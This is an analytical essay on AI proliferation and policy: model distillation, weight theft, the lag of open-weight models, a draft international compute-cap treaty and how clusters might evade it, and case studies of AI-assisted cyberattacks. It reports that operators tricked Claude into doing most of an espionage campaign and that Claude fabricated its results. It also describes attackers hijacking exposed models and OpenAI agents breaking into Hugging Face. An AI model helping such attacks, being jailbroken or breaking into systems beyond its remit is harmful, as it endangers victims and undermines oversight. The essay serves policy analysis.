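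Unlike a company's own restraint, a national rule applies to every developer in the country. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight systems, so if one company withholds a model, that does little to limit access if the others publish theirs. But China can't control what developers elsewhere publish, and copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 will stay in circulation whatever it decides.

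### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distill a closed model without its weights by training another model on its answers to a large number of questions. This can be much cheaper than discovering by trial and error how to produce such answers, especially when they include worked solutions to difficult problems. The copy is incomplete because it learns only from what appears in those answers.

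Training a copy through distillation still takes chips and staff, so distillation mostly helps rival companies. But if one of those companies publishes the copy's weights, people who could never have done the distillation themselves can use it too. Distillation can therefore reduce how far everyone else lags behind the leading developers.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing the same to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A developer's own records are the best evidence of such copying, but outsiders can't inspect them, and both accusers were competing with the companies they accused.

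Evidence from the finished models is weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Models can resemble each other because one learned from the other, or because both learned from the same public text, which now includes a lot of AI-generated writing.

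Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks fit the accusation. This makes sense if Fable refused to demonstrate attacks, since Moonshot could not have copied answers that Fable never gave. But Kimi K3 would also have done poorly if Moonshot had not trained it much on hacking.

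If refusals limit what a rival can copy from a closed model, the model's safeguards also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills. They can't prevent that spread, because a developer can train those skills into its own model directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

### Stealing the weights

Stolen weights are a complete copy of the model, including the skills that the hosted version refuses to use. The thief needs no training run, can remove the refusals, and doesn't have to wait for the usual lag. The thief could also take a model that the developer has decided not to release to the public.

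Insiders are a risk as well as hackers. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them on the internet. Companies now guard their best models far more closely, but some employees still need access, which puts them among the likelier thieves. In May 2025 Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated employees.

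Large models are slightly harder to steal because their files take longer to transfer. Sending 1.4 terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 31 hours, so a developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a chance to stop the transfer. An employee who can copy the files to a disk avoids those controls.

A state that stole a frontier model might not share the weights, because it would want to keep them from rivals and hide the theft. It would also have the hardware to run the model. Theft therefore mostly helps powerful outsiders catch up, unless the thief sells or leaks the copy. Theft also weakens a pause, because a model that a developer has finished but held back can still be stolen. Anthropic gave protecting its weights as one reason for delaying its next training run to January.

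### Does the lag give defenders time?

If downloadable models reach today's frontier in about six months, defenders with access to closed models could spend those months finding and fixing weaknesses. AISI calls this period "preparation time". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies the same reasoning to the risk of AI takeover. If the closed models were safe and the open ones were not, the closed models would have about six months to warn people and help plan a response.

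Anthropic gave defenders a head start by releasing Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to Fasano and colleagues, these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. This is good evidence that a head start helps defenders find flaws. Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, and the owner of every affected computer then has to install the repair.

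A published security fix can help an attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the original flaws from the changes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. The attack could read the files of anyone who loaded a malicious web page, and the computing cost about $1,000. Publishing more fixes gives attackers more such hints, so the head start is most useful when software makers deliver fixes almost as soon as they publish them.

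Access also affects how much time defenders get. The months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 helped the organisations Anthropic had selected. A hospital or small software company outside that group may have had no comparable model until GLM-5.3 appeared, when attackers got it too.

Preparation also takes money and attention. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) urged organisations to get ready for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious actors. Organisations that couldn't keep up with ordinary security updates before the warning may not manage to in the six months after it.

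### The case for open weights

Many careful people want open-weight models for ordinary reasons. AISI notes that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it without fearing that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Researchers can also study the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. AISI's own staff do this work.

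Defenders use the models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help, according to Axios. Requests to examine an attack can closely resemble requests to carry one out. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management, told The Next Web that this was overstated. The break-in supports the narrower point that defenders need at least one capable model that will not refuse their requests. Developers of closed models could meet much of this need by giving security teams special access, if they approved applicants quickly enough for an emergency.

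Another argument for open models is political. Artzi suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that a variety of models could keep power from concentrating in a few companies and prevent a single way of thinking from taking over. He points out that many supporters of openness also profit from it. Nvidia sells more chips when many organisations train and run models, and Hugging Face's business is sharing them. Closed developers have the opposite interest. Since both sides have commercial motives, there is reason to consider test results before either side's public arguments.

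*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, makes the opposing case that nearly all the defences Amodei proposes assume that bad actors do not have the weights. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Amodei has written that open models may carry a higher risk, but he wants safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

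Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long defended open models, wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that he thought a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models was a good balance, because it left time to watch for danger while open models remained useful. The lags measured since then in cyber capabilities are six months or less.

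In early autumn Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of unusual harm. In October, software makers disclosed so many serious vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software.

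His reassessment still relies on a useful distinction between finding a flaw and using it to do harm. In the Firefox example, an attacker would also have to get people to visit the malicious page. A rise in disclosed flaws can be a good sign, since defenders may have found them first. But a month without visible disaster was not strong evidence of safety, because criminals need time to build a new model into their work and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

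## Training a capable model outside an international agreement

Anyone who wants a model more capable than any published one must either steal it or train it. Governments could try to prevent such training by limiting how much computation anyone may use for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has proposed a treaty that would set such a limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign it, and the US–China talks of 2026 set no limit on training.

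According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty is meant to apply everywhere because a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years.

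### What the draft treaty would limit

The United States and China would lead a coalition that tries to bring in every other country. The main rules would depend on the total FLOP used in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
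| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from before the draft, took about three times that much compute to train. The FLOP threshold in China's draft export controls is a hundred times the cap.

The treaty would also control chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common data-centre chips, would have to keep their chips in a registered, monitored facility. Owners could still run existing models on them. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Tracking new chips is practical because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

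The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, improves AI chips or helps people train models outside monitored facilities. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

To catch cheats, governments would use their intelligence agencies, interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also demand to inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The treaty's council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Sanctions would normally be the first response to a violation, but the draft also allows cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort, even in countries that never joined.

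### The cap in chips, time and money

An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $1.4 million.

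Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed, which cuts the same run to about 281,000 chip-hours. In the table below, the shorter time in each row uses their assumption and the longer one uses 4 × 10¹⁴. The prices are based on their 2025 estimate of $500,000 for 16 chips, and the power figures exclude cooling.

| H100 chips | Price of the chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Treaty's target for finding the cluster |
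|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 11 kW | 2 to 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 70 kW | 117 to 289 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 700 kW | 12 to 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 MW | 1.2 to 2.9 days | Day 1 |

Under the faster assumption, each target comes at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a training run at the cap. A government that missed the target for a 100-chip cluster by a few months could therefore be too late to stop such a run.

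A wealthy individual or a successful criminal group could afford 100 chips, though they would also need skilled staff, training data and a budget for failed attempts. The treaty relies less on cost as a barrier than on Scher and colleagues' judgement that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, using the training methods of 2025, isn't dangerous yet.

### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap can match a run of 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP using today's methods. The time needed to match a model that took *C* FLOP is therefore

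*t* = ln(*C* / 10²⁴) / ln(*g*).

A model trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, used 460 times as much computation as the cap allows. A run at the cap can match that model after about 5.6 years if efficiency triples every year, or after 1.5 years if it grows 60-fold a year.

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text,

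*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and the other symbols on the right are constants. They then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The growth that best fits the data shows how much further each parameter and each word of training text went as methods improved. A later paper by Ho and others, from 2025, used scores on a range of tests and found a sixfold yearly gain with its main method, though its other methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold gains.

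The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author. For each of several levels of ability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and measured how fast the computation needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The yearly gains ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, depending on the level. The median was 16-fold, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. He forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

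One reader objected that such a wide range of results meant the method was unreliable, and suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had raised the average. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. The reader accepted this, but still thought the method overstated progress because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. He nevertheless predicted that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall about 13-fold in a year.

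Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these and other estimates. Its author's best guess is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The lowest figure in the table below comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by Hans Gundlach and others that the Epoch AI article discusses.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Years until a run at the cap matches 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
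|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and others | 2.2× | 7.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 5.6 |
| Ho and others, 2025, main method | 6× | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 10× | 2.7 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2.2 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 1.5 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how little computation followers need to reach an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. A follower can distill the leader's model, and researchers don't usually count the leader's computation in the follower's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, mostly in the years before this kind of copying became common in large language models.

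Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and others found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the measured yearly progress may therefore come from developers using a few good ideas in ever larger runs. However, their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their figure for runs of 10²³ FLOP is a long extrapolation.

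All the estimates also rely on limited data, because leading companies rarely disclose how much computation they use. Under the newsletter's 80% range, the wait in the worked example could be from about 1.6 to 8.8 years.

Better training methods can help a small group more than extra chips. Sixteen chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take five years to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency triples every year, a group that waited 18 months before starting could use the same chips to have an equally good model about two and a half years from now. This works only if other people keep improving the methods and the group learns about the improvements, which the treaty's research limits are meant to prevent.

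### What the research limits would change

All of these estimates come from years without the treaty, when companies trained larger models, shared many of their methods and hired thousands of people to improve them. A cap alone would slow some of this progress, because nobody could build larger models for others to copy, and methods that help most in large runs would bring less benefit.

If the research limits also worked well and efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 15 years before a training run at the cap could match the model in the example. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery made in secret, or a leak of a leading company's unpublished methods, could undo years of successful enforcement.

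Developers could also keep training small models to copy the large ones that already exist, so efficiency might grow quickly until the small models had gained most of what they could from copying. The 60-fold figure is therefore more relevant to matching an existing model than to training one that surpasses them all.

Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor research because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic skills in the field. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, especially if they were trying an approach that needed few chips.

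AI systems could also do the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty, they judged that existing models weren't obviously able to speed up the development of superintelligence by much. By September 2026, Amodei thought this was changing. The treaty mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to automate AI research would also require controls on its use, which would be more invasive. Those controls would be especially hard to apply to a model that a small group had already downloaded.

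### Training over the internet

The rule on registering chips assumes that a large training run needs many chips in one place. Normally it does, because the chips exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sending the updates for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

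A technique called DiLoCo lets the machines communicate much less often.

1. Each site gets a copy of the model and trains it on its own data.
2. After as many as 500 steps, the sites send one another the total change to their copies.
3. They combine these changes into one model, and each site continues from there.

Merging once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years of communication to about 10. Developers then compress the changes, and some send them during the next round of training. Developers can also split one model among several machines, so a computer too small to hold the whole model can take part.

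Each site trains alone for many steps, which makes training less efficient, and efficiency falls further as the number of sites grows. Splitting a run among eight sites has about the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Several companies have trained models on machines connected over the internet. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Its machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates to the model. By December 2025, the largest run of this kind had used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the largest ordinary runs used. At that time, a network called Templar was training a 72-billion-parameter model.

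The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent 5-fold a year for the largest ordinary runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade. For comparison, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have completed a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An AI network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could complete one of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

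Even the smaller of these would be 20 times the treaty's cap. The largest decentralised runs of 2025 were far from the frontier, but they reached more than half the cap. At the speed Epoch AI measured, Templar could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days. If the largest runs had grown 20-fold a year, they would have passed the cap in early 2026.

The treaty would restrict research on decentralised training, but methods already published would remain available. Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on the subject.

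Large companies can also divide a training run among distant sites, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as a separate development from training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches such a run across a dozen sites with a total power supply of 10 gigawatts. Each site would still be an enormous data centre, so dividing the run would do little to hide it.

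### Could a run stay hidden?

Satellite images can show the buildings, power equipment and waste heat of a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find most sites of that size. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and think those below 100 may be quite hard to find. For smaller clusters, governments would have to rely mainly on sales records, undercover operations, informants and offers to buy chips from their owners.

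A network of volunteers can't easily hide, because it has to recruit strangers, and an investigator could join. The network would break the draft treaty even if each volunteer owned only one chip, because the treaty counts chips that work together as a single cluster. Stopping it might still be difficult if thousands of participants lived in countries with little interest in enforcing the rule.

A secret group would do better to own all the machines itself. It could put 16 chips at each of 63 sites, for a total of 1,008. Each site would be within the limit, and its chips would use about as much power as 16 American homes. In one data centre, these chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Spread across the 63 sites, they would need about 65 days to train an equally good model, if the efficiency loss that Epoch AI reports grows steadily with the number of sites.

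The group would have to buy chips worth about $31 million without attracting attention. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips, and smuggling is already common. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so a thousand would be at most 1% of that trade. The group may be at greater risk from the people who rent the sites and install and repair the chips, any of whom could report the project in return for protection.

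A small group could therefore plausibly hide a single run near the cap, but probably not one a thousand times larger. A state has a better chance of hiding a run because it can use military sites and punish informants. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the treaty and secret projects by member states as two of the main threats, and they aim their plans for intelligence and inspections largely at these.

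### Models that no cap recalls

A group with 16 chips has little reason to spend years training its own model when much better ones are free to download. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. By October 2026, China's largest training runs had used about 20 times the cap. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the published models, so they try to limit how much anyone can improve those models.

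That is the purpose of the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training. A group with 16 chips could reach that limit in roughly two and a half to six months. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would take one to three weeks. Weakening a downloaded model's refusals takes far less computation than either, so the treaty would not prevent it.

Further training may also be easier to spread over the internet than training from scratch. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is having the model attempt problems, and separate machines can do this with slightly outdated copies. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A group could use the same method to strengthen a downloaded model in one dangerous subject, if it had suitable problems and a way to score the answers.

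The chip rule makes it harder to run the largest models. An unregistered cluster may have at most 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and a compressed copy of Kimi K3 needs about 1,400. But smaller models with dangerous capabilities, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, would fit easily.

### Do the limits fail, or do they buy years?

People who expect the limits to fail can point to the low cost of training and the models already in circulation. If efficiency continues to grow 10-fold or more a year, then in under three years a training run at the cap will match the largest models of 2025, and small clusters are hard to find. This argument assumes that progress stays fast after the leading companies stop training larger models, that outsiders learn the new methods, and that attackers could do great harm with a model of that strength.

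Scher and colleagues instead argue that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, a claim they kept in the version published in July 2026. They assume that superintelligence needs far more computation than the cap allows, that the research limits hold and that the United States and China both enforce the rules. If superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods (an illustrative figure) and efficiency grew 10-fold a year, a run at the cap could produce it after four years. If the research limits reduced that growth to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 23 years.

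The two arguments mostly concern different dangers. The treaty would come too late to stop criminals from getting today's published models, and it could only slow their efforts to improve them. It has a much better chance of delaying systems far more capable than any that exist, because training them would probably still require large clusters that governments can find. The length of the delay depends more on the limits on research than on the exact cap.

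How low a compute cap must be also depends on when the treaty takes effect. If governments took three years to agree and training efficiency grew 10-fold each year, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 10²⁷ now. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it to 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in about a month. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips as well as data centres.

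## Cyberattacks by low-skill attackers using AI

In the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking, the attackers used existing models rather than training their own. Most used Anthropic's Claude as a hosted service, through ordinary accounts or stolen access. These cases show how much of an attack a person can now hand over to a model. They are weaker evidence that AI made the attackers more capable, because nobody knows how much the same people could have done without it.

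### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and calls the group GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

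The operators tricked Claude into treating the attack as legitimate work. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. If the person spent 2 minutes when Claude worked for one hour, and 10 minutes when it worked for four, Claude worked 24 to 30 times as long. At that ratio, one person could in principle have supervised about two dozen such attacks at once.

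Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is weak evidence about low-resource actors, because GTG-1002 was professional and well funded. Anthropic argued that less experienced groups could now potentially do the same, partly because the operators relied on freely available hacking tools. But the operators also needed skill to connect those tools to Claude, coordinate many copies of it and recognise false results. Connecting the tools has since become easier, because anyone can download ready-made frameworks that do much of that work. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen several attackers use them.

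### Lone criminals and small groups

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describe attackers with far fewer resources. All the attackers in the table used Claude.

| Who acted | Skill and resources | What Claude did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data thief, 2025 (GTG-2002) | Worked alone, with their own preferred methods | Broke into networks, chose data to steal, set ransoms | Probably at least 17 victims; demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
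| A British ransomware seller, 2025 (GTG-5004) | Apparently unable to write the software alone | Wrote the ransomware | On sale for $400 to $1,200; no victims reported |
| A French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 (GTG-50029) | Worked alone, on stolen access to Claude | Helped find and exploit flaws, and built a site for searching stolen data | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang, 2026 (GTG-50014) | Several criminals with their own tools | Did nearly all the work in one series of thefts | Over a terabyte from one company; data on about 200 customers of another |
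| A Russian-speaking extortionist, 2026 (GTG-50020) | Had robbed hotel-booking and finance sites before | Ran attacks on many targets in parallel | 26 gigabytes from one victim; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| A Chinese group including two students, 2026 (GTG-10007) | Computing students, one a former intern at a security company | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock | About 50 targets; three breaches described |

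A model can supply a skill that an attacker lacks, or save them time on work they could do themselves. Most of these cases are better evidence of saved time than of supplied skill. For example, the data thief gave Claude a file of attack methods, and one of the Chinese students was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic presents the hacktivist as a beginner whom AI had raised to the level of a state team, but doesn't establish what this person could do before using AI.

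The ransomware seller is the clearest case of AI supplying a skill that an attacker lacked. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not write encryption software or fix its faults without Claude. But criminals could already rent ransomware before chatbots could write it, so the case mainly shows a new supplier entering an existing market. It would matter more if such sellers made ransomware cheaper or harder to stop.

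A fraud described in the same report is better evidence that a model can replace years of training. North Korea sends workers to take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false names, and uses their wages to fund weapons. It used to train these workers for years. Anthropic found some who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet passed interviews and kept engineering jobs. By keeping them on, their employers unknowingly provided an outside check on the quality of their work. But these workers had a state's resources behind them, and doing an acceptable job is easier than breaking into a defended network.

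Anthropic also blocked a group of North Korean hackers from using Claude before they had sent it any requests. Losing access did not stop the group's campaign, which outside researchers say went on to compromise more than 140 victims. The hackers may have used another developer's model, or no model at all.

The hacktivist's campaign was the most alarming because one person achieved so much. They took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a platform for political campaigns. They then combined stolen data with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and built a site where anyone could look up members of a political movement by name. A capable programmer could have built this without AI, but probably not alone in a few months.

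The cases in Anthropic's September report don't quite support its claim, as described by CyberScoop, that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. One Russian espionage group in the report compromised companies that run hotel wifi to reach particular guests, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It could draw on far more than hacking skill. Anthropic also found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful.

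Money was less of a barrier than skill. The hacktivist used Claude for a month without paying, with access codes that paying customers had left exposed. Members of the ShinyHunters operation likewise used codes they found while robbing companies. Stolen codes also make an attacker's requests look like a legitimate customer's, but the developer can still monitor them, and Anthropic eventually found these attackers.

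Holding back the strongest models seems to have helped too. Apart from one case of distillation, the misuse Anthropic described involved only its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

### An agent that ran on other people's models

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers mistook it for a real model and sent it the complete instructions for an AI agent. The agent was meant to plan its attacks using other people's unprotected models, so that the models' owners paid for the computing. It would steal databases and passwords, and install programs on victims' machines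 to mine cryptocurrency for the attackers. The attackers gave it about 74 tools and allowed it to take 100,000 steps without human approval.

This is good evidence of the attackers' intentions but not of their results, because the decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out that Symantec doesn't say how many victims the agent compromised. The 100,000 steps were the most the agent was allowed to take, and a weak model might lose track of its task after a few dozen.

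Symantec's researchers said that none of the techniques was new but that combining them in one agent "lowers the skill required", according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. That would be true for anyone who received the finished agent, but whoever assembled its 74 tools probably already knew a good deal.

Two security companies, Sysdig and Zenity Labs, have also seen similar attempts. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* describes an attack tool that Sysdig found running on an exposed model in June. Its makers were still testing it, and Sysdig did not see them use it on anyone else. Zenity Labs recorded three operators taking over exposed model servers between March and May. One of them aimed an automated attack at a French auction site.

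Attackers have many models to hijack. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers found 175,000 open servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own machines. About half could take actions as well as write text. An attacker who takes over a server needs no chips of their own, but gets only the model its owner installed, which may be small.

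Attackers can also buy stolen access to better models. Infobae describes an underground shop that sold access to models from more than 30 providers far below the normal price. In May 2026 a criminal who had broken into a company's cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, many apparently on behalf of paying customers. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports this case, citing the security company CrowdStrike.

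### Who found the flaws of Black October

The security problems of "Black October" 2026 made even Lambert nervous about his defence of open models. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows five critical CVEs that became public between 16 and 23 October.

| Problem | Fixed or contained | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in the programming language PHP, called PHP2Shell | 21 October | 24 firewalls compromised |
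| A flaw in Brotli, which unpacks compressed data | 21 October | Some, according to the US cybersecurity agency; few details |
| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners; number of victims unknown |
| A flaw of maximum severity in GitLab, which stores software projects | 21 October | None reported |
| Eight weak keys at eMudhra, which certifies websites | 17 October | None reported |

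The PHP2Shell flaws matter most for the claim about outsiders, because AI clearly helped to find them and about 70% of websites run PHP. Defenders found them. The security firm Calif was first and had built working attacks by early August, using OpenAI's tools together with human expertise. OpenAI and the Google-owned company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

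Researchers had suspected part of the problem for years but could not turn it into an attack. WIRED dates the earlier findings to 2024. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, says people had raised the possibility as early as 2004. A Wiz researcher said the weakness had been useless to an attacker, "at least, not a human one". Calif's Ryan Austin warned that none of the models finds every flaw "with simple prompts".

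Criminals learned of the flaws before most users could repair them. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, says details leaked well before the fix. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the announcement and doesn't know how the attacker learned enough to try it. After the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes, and later millions.

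Very few of these attempts are known to have worked. An attack on PHP2Shell has to fit the particular software on each target, so sending the same one to a million websites achieves little. On 24 October the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attacks. Two days later Dream Research, a security firm, reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

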